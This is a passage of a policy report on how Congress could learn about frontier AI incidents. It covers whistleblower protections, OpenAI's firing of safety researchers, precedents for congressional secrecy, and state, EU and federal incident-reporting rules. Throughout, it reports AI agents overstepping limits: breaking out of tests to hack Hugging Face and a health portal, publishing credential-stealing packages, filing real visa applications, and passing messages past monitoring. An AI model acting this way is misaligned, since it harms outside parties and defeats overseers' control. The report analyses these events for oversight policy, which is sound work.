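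The danger must also be catastrophic, which the act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported harm near that scale from the 2026 intrusions. An employee who had warned about them beforehand would have needed to argue that the same weakness could lead to far greater harm.

SB 53 protects reports to "a federal authority", but it is unclear whether that includes a congressional committee. The table compares the options for an employee who fears a danger that doesn't involve illegal conduct.

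| Who the employee tells | Existing federal law | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager | Perhaps, at a federal contractor | Yes, for risk staff and catastrophic dangers | Yes |
| A member or committee of Congress | Perhaps, at a federal contractor | Unclear | Yes |
| An outside evaluator such as METR | No | No | No |
| A journalist | No | No | No |

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

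Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face intrusion. Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said the three safety researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It did not publish the details.

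The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said the company told him only verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and did not say what he had done wrong. He said "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni recalled being told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property, and the three wrote in their letter to OpenAI's safety leaders that he had removed sensitive details from material before passing it on.

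Wang said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She said her access dated from earlier work and that she had been unable to get the IT staff to remove it. So even by the researchers' own account, contact with METR does not explain all three dismissals.

The two sides may be describing some of the same events, since an employee can be right to talk to an evaluator and still tell it too much. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, which could be useful to an attacker. METR might know what it received, but it declined to comment to NPR. Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators. Those messages would make it harder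 for either side to prove what the researchers and Greenblatt had discussed.

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner said it had fired him partly for sharing a safety document with outside researchers. He too said he had removed sensitive material from the document. Zvi summarized Aschenbrenner's account in *OpenAI #8* but warned that it was only one side of the story.

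The researchers probably had no legal protection for talking to METR. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Nolan, noted that existing law protects California employees who report internally or to the government, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He thought the law probably should not protect those disclosures, though he withheld judgement on the firings. Grassley's bill would not have protected the researchers either, because its list of recipients does not include private evaluators.

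Bullock's caution seems right for outside groups in general, since a company cannot keep secrets if each employee may choose whom to tell, but less right for an evaluator the company has invited in. Congress has relied heavily on METR's report, and METR relied on long conversations with OpenAI staff. If those staff now fear that a frank answer could get them fired, the next report may be worse. Congress could protect honest answers to an invited evaluator without protecting every leak to a private organisation.

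Some members responded, including Casar, who within days called the dismissals "outrageous" and promised to demand an explanation. In an October 29 letter, twenty House Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and sought a promise not to fire staff who share safety information. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. Even if it made such a promise, an employee would find it hard to enforce.

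### Partial knowledge and dangerous details

An employee may misjudge a problem because they see only a small part of it. The OpenAI staff who advised in June that there was no need to stop the test had seen agents passing messages but did not foresee where this would lead. An employee who reported the same alert to Congress might have made it sound trivial, or far more alarming than the evidence justified. A member who wanted publicity could then have published the account before anyone checked it.

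Congress has good reason not to treat one employee's account as a finding, but that is not a reason to hear from fewer people. At OpenAI, different teams had seen different warning signs, which the company's leaders failed to connect. A committee that heard from employees on several of those teams might have connected them. Legal protection would make it more likely that more than one employee came forward.

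Disclosures that contain dangerous details are a harder problem. Grassley's bill protects disclosures to any of the 535 voting members of Congress but does not specify how an employee should make them. An employee could email a working attack on unpatched software to an office that cannot store it securely. But without a protected way to tell Congress, a worried employee may go to a reporter or a private group instead, which is not obviously safer.

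Employees of intelligence agencies can already report certain serious wrongdoing to Congress by going through an inspector general to the House and Senate intelligence committees, whose staff are used to handling secrets. But officials can block such a narrow route. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld from those committees a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it urgent and credible. For AI, Congress could let employees report to any member, but name one or two committee offices, with secure storage and technical help, to receive anything that might assist an attacker.

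Most useful disclosures would not need to include such details. One of the OpenAI employees could have told a committee that a colleague had sent executives a warning about monitoring, and given the date and the names of those who replied. That information would not help a rival or hacker. The committee could then have asked OpenAI for the exchange from that date, and the chair could have subpoenaed it if the company refused.

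## Can Congress keep and use technical secrets?

Critics of disclosure doubt that members of Congress and their staff would protect dangerous technical details, and some also doubt that they would understand them. Congress has handled secret technical material since 1946, first on nuclear weapons and later on intelligence, so there is a long record to check both doubts against.

### Does Congress leak?

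The Trump administration did not tell any member of Congress before US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Trump later explained that "Congress has a tendency to leak," according to OPB's *Top Republicans praise Venezuela operation as some lawmakers question legal authority* (2026). PolitiFact pointed out that administrations usually warn at least eight senior members before such an operation.

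The most recent leak blamed on Congress is poor evidence that Congress can't keep secrets. In June 2025 someone leaked a preliminary assessment that American bombing had damaged Iran's nuclear sites less than Trump claimed. Axios' *Trump to limit sharing classified info with Congress after leak* (2025) reported that the administration planned to respond by sharing less classified material with Congress. Speaker Mike Johnson blamed Democrats, according to Axios' *Leaks are a problem* (2025). But Good Morning America noted that the administration had not publicly alleged that the leak came from the system it uses to send secrets to Congress. In a letter published by the House Intelligence Committee (2025), the signers told the Attorney General and the FBI director that they knew of no evidence identifying the source.

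The clearer cases of leaks by members of Congress are old. StrategyPage's *Selective Secrets* (2006) recounts that Senator Patrick Leahy gave up his seat on the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1987 over a leak about the Iran-Contra affair, and that Representative Robert Torricelli exposed a CIA source in Guatemala in 1995. Neither case was simple carelessness, because the draft report Leahy showed a reporter was unclassified and the source Torricelli exposed was linked to the killing of an American.

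The best evidence comes from the intelligence agencies, which had every reason to complain if Congress leaked their secrets. In the CIA's 1997 study *Sharing Secrets with Lawmakers*, intelligence officials gave Congress "high marks" for protecting information. Apart from a few well-known and dated examples, none of the officials interviewed could name a leak by a member or an aide. But the study also found that people who leak intelligence are rarely identified, so some untraced leaks may have come from Congress. The executive branch leaks too. In 1985, when the CIA's director accused the intelligence committees of leaking, Senator Leahy replied that newspapers kept printing intelligence his committee had never seen (Los Angeles Times' *Administration Is Accused of CIA Leaks*).

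This fairly good record comes mostly from members who are used to handling secrets. The CIA study describes an analyst who briefed a member with no national security background. The member said the public needed to know what she had heard. When the analyst reminded her that it was classified, she answered, "Well, I'm declassifying it." Her staff talked her out of it. A committee that deals mainly with commerce or technology could have several members like her.

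Congress's safeguards for classified information also leave a gap, because an AI developer's own logs are not usually classified. Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) describes security offices in both chambers, approved safes, and investigations of suspected breaches. House members swear an oath not to disclose classified information, although senators do not. A House member who published a developer's unclassified log would probably not break that oath. When it adopts its rules in January, the House could extend the oath and the storage requirements to sensitive records from AI developers.

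### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons and nuclear power. The same law set up a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives to oversee the agency. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* explains how the committee came to be regarded as one of the most powerful in congressional history.

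The commission had to keep the joint committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities, so members did not have to know what to ask for. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and required all other agencies to supply atomic information on request. From 1951, before the commission could exchange restricted atomic data with another country, it also had to put the proposal before the committee for 30 days while Congress was in session, which gave the committee time to object.

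The committee also had the staff to use what it received. It employed about 20 people, while the law allowed most standing committees only four professionals and six clerks. It could set its own salaries, hire outside experts, and borrow the agency's personnel and facilities.

Congress still needed political pressure to enforce the legal duty. In the 1950s the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, withheld some information because, he said, he was also a confidential adviser to the President. Senator Clinton Anderson led a bitter fight against him, and in 1958 Strauss declined another term. The committee's senators agreed to confirm his successor only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run the agency.

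The committee's secrecy was imperfect. In 1949 one of its members, Senator Edwin Johnson, revealed on television that the United States was working on a far more powerful bomb. In 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost part of a secret history of the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train. The committee's staff had written the history and sent it to him to check. Congress would face a similar risk if it sent an agent's logs to outside experts.

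A more lasting problem was that the joint committee kept secrets from the rest of Congress. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out only after he became a member of the joint committee in 1971. A 1974 White House memo acknowledged that many members of Congress felt poorly informed about nuclear matters, even though the joint committee published numerous unclassified reports.

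The committee also grew close to the commission and shared its enthusiasm for nuclear power. One committee member, Craig Hosmer, complained in 1960 that nobody could tell which decisions belonged to which body. Some people had seen this closeness as an advantage. According to a memo in CIA's *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, Senator Mike Mansfield wanted a similar committee for intelligence, partly because the atomic programme did not face sporadic investigations and embarrassing questions on the Senate floor. By 1976 the campaign group Common Cause was calling the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and Congress abolished the committee the next year.

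These events show the risks of a single expert committee on AI, which the Center for American Progress supports. Such a committee could learn a great deal and keep most of it secret, but it would need members who are sceptical of the industry and a duty to report regularly to other members of Congress. The joint committee's worst failures came from sharing too little information and not being critical enough, which are not the failures that critics of disclosure usually fear.

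### Notice to the intelligence committees

Until the mid-1970s, subcommittees of the Armed Services committees oversaw the CIA. Many people thought the subcommittees were too close to the agency, and the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* quotes a description of their attitude as "benign neglect". After the press revealed that the CIA had spied on Americans opposed to the Vietnam War, the Senate and the House each set up a permanent intelligence committee.

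Congress reused the language of the atomic energy law. Under 50 U.S.C. 3091, the President must ensure that both committees are "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Section 3092 requires agency heads to report significant planned activities and significant failures, among other things. Section 3093 sets stricter rules for covert action, which the Congressional Research Service (2019) defines, following the statute, as activity meant to influence conditions abroad without revealing the US government's role. The procedure, set out in Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* and the Belfer Center's *Confrontation or Collaboration?*, works as follows:

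1. The President approves the action in a written "finding", at the latest within 48 hours of the decision.
2. The President reports the finding to both committees as soon as possible, and before the action starts.
3. In extraordinary circumstances affecting vital national interests, the President may tell only the "Gang of Eight": the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee. The President must give written reasons.
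4. Within 180 days, the President must give all members of the two committees access to the finding or explain to them why the limit is still essential.
5. A President who gives no advance notice must inform the full committees "in a timely fashion" afterwards and explain the delay.

The committees cannot veto a covert action, but they can object in private and refuse to refill the fund that pays for such actions.

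The weakest part of the procedure has been the phrase "in a timely fashion", which the law still does not define as a number of days. In January 1986 President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and ordered the CIA not to tell Congress. Members found out about ten months later, after a Lebanese magazine published the story. Congress then tried to tighten the rules, but the first President Bush vetoed the 1990 intelligence bill, partly over this issue. He signed a nearly identical one in 1991, according to Conner's *Intelligence Oversight*.

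The Gang of Eight can evidently keep a secret. Scripps News' *Democrats slam Trump for not notifying Congress before Maduro raid* notes that the Obama administration briefed its members on events leading up to the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. But critics complain that the members "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel" or discuss what they heard with committee colleagues. Presidents have also stretched the rule that lets them limit notice of covert action to the eight. Dennis Blair, nominated in 2009 to lead the intelligence agencies, told senators that officials should not have limited notice of the warrantless surveillance programme or the CIA's detention programme in this way, because neither had been covert action, the Federation of American Scientists reported. In June 2025, the Trump administration warned Republicans but not Democrats about the coming strike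 on Iran, according to PolitiFact.

A similar limit would suit only a few AI secrets, such as an unpatched flaw that could disable a power grid. Senior leaders are busy and rarely technical, and a leader who can't consult an engineer is unlikely to notice that an explanation is wrong. Informal contact already has some of these drawbacks. In late July, Mark Warner, the Senate Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, was due to meet OpenAI's Sam Altman, but his spokesperson would not disclose the agenda, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*. No rule requires Warner to tell his committee what he learned.

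### Agencies and private companies

The atomic energy and intelligence laws bind government officials. AI developers are private firms, and no comparable federal law requires them to keep a congressional committee informed. Congress could pass one, but it would have less everyday leverage over developers than over agencies, whose budgets it controls and whose heads the Senate confirms. Developers get most of their money from investors and customers, and their boards choose their chief executives. They can also spend money to influence elections, which agencies cannot, so a committee could grow even closer to the industry than the atomic energy committee did to its agency.

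Companies would be easier to oversee than the executive branch in one respect. Presidents have claimed constitutional authority to withhold notice of secret operations, and courts have been reluctant to settle such disputes. If Congress required a company to report, the company could challenge the law or argue about its meaning, but it could not claim the constitutional authority of a separate branch of government.

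Officials can give Congress advance notice of a covert action because they plan it. A developer could likewise give advance notice of a risky test or a new model, but not of an intrusion that nobody planned.

### What Congress does with what it receives

Intelligence agencies told the CIA's researcher that Congress read very little of the finished intelligence they sent. They saw an advantage in this, because a committee that had received a report could not later claim it had not been told. The Senate Intelligence Committee learned this after a bomb killed 19 American airmen at the Khobar Towers complex in Saudi Arabia in 1996. Its chairman criticised the Secretary of Defense for not acting on warnings in intelligence reports, then found that the committee had received the same reports and done nothing with them. A developer could similarly send a committee thousands of pages of logs and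 truthfully say that it had told Congress.

Members also tended to accept analysts' judgements without examining them. Before the 1991 Gulf War, analysts briefed the Senate Intelligence Committee almost daily on the strength of Iraq's army, but nobody compared that army with American forces for the committee. Several senators voted against the war largely because of those briefings, and felt misled when coalition forces won quickly. In AI, the equivalent would be a committee that hears how often a model broke into a practice network but never asks what safeguards the public version has.

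#### The April 2026 briefings

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave House Homeland Security Committee staff separate classified briefings on their new cyber-capable models. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* described them as among the first briefings the two companies had given lawmakers on the subject. The briefings covered the models' implications for critical infrastructure and a White House memo that accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI said it had held several such briefings with House and Senate committees that week, and Anthropic said it briefed congressional staff regularly.

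The briefings show that developers will discuss sensitive abilities with Congress in private, without a subpoena and before an incident becomes public. Such briefings can still miss incidents that the developer has not detected. A Claude model had already broken into another organisation's system in January, but Anthropic did not find out until August at the earliest. Staff could have asked how the company would detect such an event, and even a weak answer would have been useful.

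Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) reported that Anthropic also briefed committee members on its Mythos model at a closed session in May. According to a source quoted by CyberScoop, members asked how to preserve America's lead in computing power, whether the government was using Mythos, and how the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic affected this. These were sensible policy questions. Members may also have asked how Anthropic tested the model or monitored its agents, but the published account doesn't mention such questions.

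#### What members ask in open session

At a House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable on April 16, one member asked whether AI systems should be allowed to make pornographic images of real people, and another worried that a model might refuse a lawful military order. Eric Burlison, the Missouri Republican who opened the meeting, asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI companies. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) records no question about logs, test environments or how companies detect failures. A roundtable has many members and little time, so it probably cannot pursue such details, even when members understand them.

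A hearing with a narrower subject went better. On June 4 Andy Ogles opened his House cybersecurity subcommittee's hearing on AI by explaining how models shorten the time it takes to find unknown software flaws. He then named which of the federal cybersecurity agency's duties he planned to check (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). The law firm Pillsbury thought policymakers were increasingly focused on operational questions, such as which systems a model can access and how developers find and fix the flaws AI creates. Good staff work can evidently prepare a member to ask about technical subjects.

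Ogles was less confident about Congress. After members saw a closed demonstration of "jailbroken" AI in April (House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026)), he told reporters that AI was advancing so fast that "Congress is light years behind".

### The experts Congress has, and the office it closed

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on new technologies. The office's board was split evenly between senators and representatives, and between the two parties. By the early 1990s the office had about 140 permanent staff and had published hundreds of reports, on subjects from missile defence to genetic testing. The new Republican majority cut off its funding in 1995, when it cost about $22 million a year. Critics said its studies took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere. The House also cut its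 committee staff by about a third that year, leaving fewer people to use technical advice.

Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could revive the office with an appropriation and new appointments instead of a new statute. The law also lets the office's board issue subpoenas. Adjusted for inflation, the old budget would be somewhat under $50 million today, nearly five times the annual allocation of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

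The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has taken over part of this work. Its science and technology team, set up in 2019 with about 50 people, grew to more than 100 within a few years. In 2021 the GAO published a framework for auditing AI systems used by federal agencies. It can examine agencies' records, so it could check how the government tests models, but it has no general right to a private developer's records. Its funding is also not secure. In 2025 House appropriators proposed to cut its budget by almost half, though Congress did not adopt the cut.

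The Congressional Research Service has about 600 staff to cover all subjects. It can explain an AI bill or a published incident report quickly, and it works confidentially for individual members. But it works mainly from public information and has no laboratory to rerun a developer's test. Neither it nor the GAO appears to publish how many of its employees could interpret an agent's logs, which would be a better measure of Congress's capacity than either agency's total staff.

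Individual members' offices can add little. Under current rules, each House member may have only two aides with security clearances, and those aides cannot see the most restricted intelligence. Senators may also have two, and those on certain committees may have a third.

### Three ways to add expertise

Congress could hire technical staff for its committees, fund a permanent expert office, or use outside evaluators who report to committees. Each would help with different parts of the work that the 2026 intrusions created.

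| Task | Committee technical staff | Permanent expert office | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice what a company's reply left out | Best placed, often within days | Could help, but more slowly | Only if asked |
| Read the logs of a few serious runs | Yes, with search tools | Yes | Yes |
| Rerun a test with the safeguards on | No | Only with a laboratory and access to the model | Best placed, if guaranteed access |
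| Compare incidents at several developers | In part | Best placed | Only if they work with all of them |

The quickest remedy is to hire technical staff for the committees. The new chairs could each hire two or three engineers in January, without a new law. Clearances would let the engineers read the government's classified test results, but engineering skill matters more for developers' own records. Pay is a serious obstacle, since a good AI security researcher can earn several times a congressional salary. Congress could let a few committees set their own pay for technical experts, as it did for the atomic energy committee. It could also borrow specialists from universities or agencies. Borrowing them from developers would be cheap but unwise, because those specialists would be judging a past and perhaps future employer.

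A permanent office would keep its knowledge when chairs and majorities change. It could also follow trends that individual inquiries miss. Chris Meserole, who leads an industry-backed safety group, told Ogles's hearing that the latest models' hacking abilities were in line with forecasts made more than a year earlier. An expert office could have told members about those forecasts before the models arrived. But a study that takes a year would be little use after an intrusion, so a revived office would need to write short assessments within weeks as well as longer reports. It would also need to publish unclassified versions so that it did not become a source of secrets for a few favoured members.

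Outside evaluators would be most useful for questions that require access to the model itself. The CIA's inspector general offers a partial precedent for making these evaluators answerable to Congress. In 1989, after Iran-Contra, Congress gave the agency an independent inspector general who must keep the intelligence committees informed of serious problems and send them a report twice a year. A similar duty for AI evaluators would prevent developers from deciding which findings reach Congress. The evaluators would still need a guaranteed right to see the records and test the model.

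The cheapest useful combination would be a small technical staff on one or two committees and a contract with evaluators who can test models. The staff would choose which company claims the evaluators should check. The Hugging Face investigation needed only a small team, so Congress would not have to recreate a laboratory to examine one serious incident. It would need staff with enough time to read the evaluators' report and enough expertise to tell whether they had examined the right records.

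## Rules that would tie disclosure to capability

Congress learned about the 2026 intrusions when the companies chose to announce them, and no federal law required the companies to tell Congress sooner. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to file reports, and members of Congress have proposed several more. The rules differ in what triggers a report, who receives it, how soon it is due, what stays confidential, what the penalty is and whether legislators see it. Under most of them, reports go to an agency that does not have to share them with legislators.

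### The seven-day rule for federal agencies

Congress already applies a rule of this kind to the government. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, an agency must tell several congressional committees within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that a major security incident has happened, even if it is not yet certain. It sends further details as it learns them.

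This approach would suit AI incidents, but the law covers only agencies' information and systems, including systems that contractors run for them, and not a developer's own test environment. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that shows the gap. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department said its systems were never compromised, so it presumably had no major incident to report to Congress. Anthropic itself told the government about the applications.

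### European and state laws

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report a "serious incident" to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of two days for reporting a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to 15 days for some other harms, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported that since August 2 the Commission has also been able to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

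OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, but the EU AI Act may not have required it to. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious harm to property, and that "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission reads the definition to include serious cybersecurity breaches, but its reading does not bind companies or courts. The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage. LawAI thinks the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, is a stronger basis for a duty to report.

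This uncertainty may already have kept one incident from being reported to regulators. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and the company has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

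The AI Office publishes nothing about the reports it receives, and the Act gives the European Parliament no routine access to them. The Act does let EU regulators share some of the information with their American counterparts. A US agency could therefore learn about an American developer's incident from EU regulators, but Congress would hear of it only if the agency passed it on.

The California Legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an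 imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must warn the authorities within 24 hours. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident would often not cover an agent that escapes from a test and hacks another company. LawAI points out that three of the law's four kinds of incident require physical harm or enormous damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which a developer can always dispute. California's government seems to agree that the definition is too narrow. It has directed state agencies, by executive order, to recommend changes that would cover loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion.

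California legislators see more than members of Congress do, but not the most useful records. Officials may share individual incident reports with the Legislature, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send it an anonymised summary every year. Large developers also send the office quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries could have given warning of a model like OpenAI's, but they are confidential, according to a staff analysis for the California State Assembly, and LawAI adds that the law does not authorise the office to share them. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to another Assembly analysis, but the final law does not require them.

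New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists the act's reporting deadline as 72 hours. In the version the legislature first passed, the reporting period began when a developer learned of facts that gave it a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act, her office said that under the agreed version the period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. That small change in wording could matter more than whether the deadline is three days or fifteen. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new state office is to report publicly each year.

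### Bills in Congress

In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to join a testing program at the Energy Department and give the Energy Secretary whatever the program needs, which could include code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A developer that refused could not release its system and would be fined at least $1 million a day.

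The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for regulation. Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that summarises the test results, then update it every year until the program ends after seven years. But the bill sets no deadline for reporting incidents. It defines an "adverse AI incident" broadly enough to include a system operating beyond its intended scope, but uses the term only to have the program estimate how likely such incidents are. *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting* (2026), from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, cites the Hugging Face intrusion as proof that the bill is needed. Government testing might have exposed the danger in advance, but after the attack OpenAI would have had to tell the Energy Department only what the department asked about.

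A Republican bill comes closer to the continuing disclosure that Casar and colleagues wanted. Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25, 2026, two days before the first alert at OpenAI. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) says developers would have seven days from discovery to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would then have 48 hours to pass the most serious incidents to congressional leaders and the chairs of relevant committees. It would also decide which models the law covers and set the thresholds for reporting, after consulting developers. The committees' senior minority members are not on the list of recipients, which would leave out senior Republicans on those committees if their party is in the minority in January.

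Three newer proposals would create a much stronger regulator in the Commerce Department, with power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to check developers and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, also uses independent checkers but requires a licence before release.
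- The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two House Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as release.

The draft SAFE AI Act would probably have covered OpenAI's research model, because it applies to internal use. But most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law, so if the President signed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. Hashim and colleagues do not describe any of the three as requiring incident reports to Congress.

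None of these three proposals would override stronger state laws, a considerable change in six months. A bipartisan draft in June proposed to block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, aimed for uniform national standards on incident reporting and audits to avoid a patchwork of state rules. One set of rules would be simpler for developers to follow, but if a federal law replaced SB 53 with a weaker duty, or sent reports only to an agency, legislators everywhere could know less. California's law already lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting rule as a substitute if it is at least as strict,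 even if that rule sends no reports to California.

All the federal bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill at about the same time. A bill passed by the new Congress could still be vetoed. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects this to favour light rules, since the administration opposes heavy ones. A reporting duty is lighter than a licensing requirement, so it may have a better chance of becoming law.

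### Amodei's plan and voluntary reporting

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for more than most of these bills would require. In June he called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The fuller plan he published on November 30 got a chilly reception outside Anthropic, as Terry (2026) describes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

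Amodei wants developers to assess every leading model when they start training it or using it internally, because a model can go wrong or be stolen before it is released. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the proposal's other main points. Developers would disclose serious incidents and share the sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, much as bank examiners do. The government could use a defined administrative process to block a training run or a release. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas.

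This plan would have applied to OpenAI's research model early. But Parekh mentions no reporting deadline or separate channel to Congress. A committee would probably have to get sensitive details from the regulator, which might be no easier than getting the administration's current framework.

Developers can also report incidents without a law requiring it. LawAI notes that OpenAI has published a framework for sharing incident information voluntarily, but warns that competition could lead a company to stop sharing. After Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process. Three federal agencies then published what Hoefer describes as voluntary practices for handling and reporting incidents. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI thinks voluntary reporting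 has proven insufficient and wants it made mandatory.

The table sets the main rules side by side.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Recipient and reporting clock | What stays confidential | Penalty | What legislators see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency security law (in force) | A major incident at a federal agency | Congress; 7 days from a reasonable basis to conclude it happened | Classified details | No fine | Notice to several committees |
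| EU AI Act and code (in force) | A serious incident | AI Office; 2 to 15 days from learning of the model's role | The reports | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | No routine access |
| SB 53 (in force) | A critical safety incident, usually with physical harm | State emergency office; 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Internal-use summaries; incident reports, unless officials share them | Up to $1 million per violation | Yearly summary; single reports if officials choose |
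| RAISE Act (January 2027) | A safety incident | State officials; 72 hours | Redacted parts of safety plans | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Yearly public report |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Energy Secretary; on request | Classified tests | At least $1 million a day | Oversight plan, updated yearly |
| Moran's bill | Incidents or capabilities above thresholds that Commerce sets | Commerce; 7 days from discovery | PYMNTS gives no rule | PYMNTS gives none | Leaders and chairs, within 48 hours, for the most serious |
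| Amodei's plan | Start of training or internal use; serious incidents | Evaluators or regulators; Parekh gives no deadline | Sensitive details | Government could block training or release | Parekh mentions no separate channel |
| Voluntary reporting | The company's judgement | The company decides | The company decides | None | What the company tells them |

### How each trigger can miss a dangerous model

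The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and SB 53 use the amount of computing power used in training to decide which models they cover. This amount is easy to measure and known before anyone has tested the model, but it only roughly indicates how dangerous the model is. LawAI notes that public data do not show whether OpenAI's research model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, so outsiders cannot tell whether SB 53 covers it. As training methods improve, models below the threshold will become more capable than today's best. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law. The threshold could easily go out of date while Congress considered the change.

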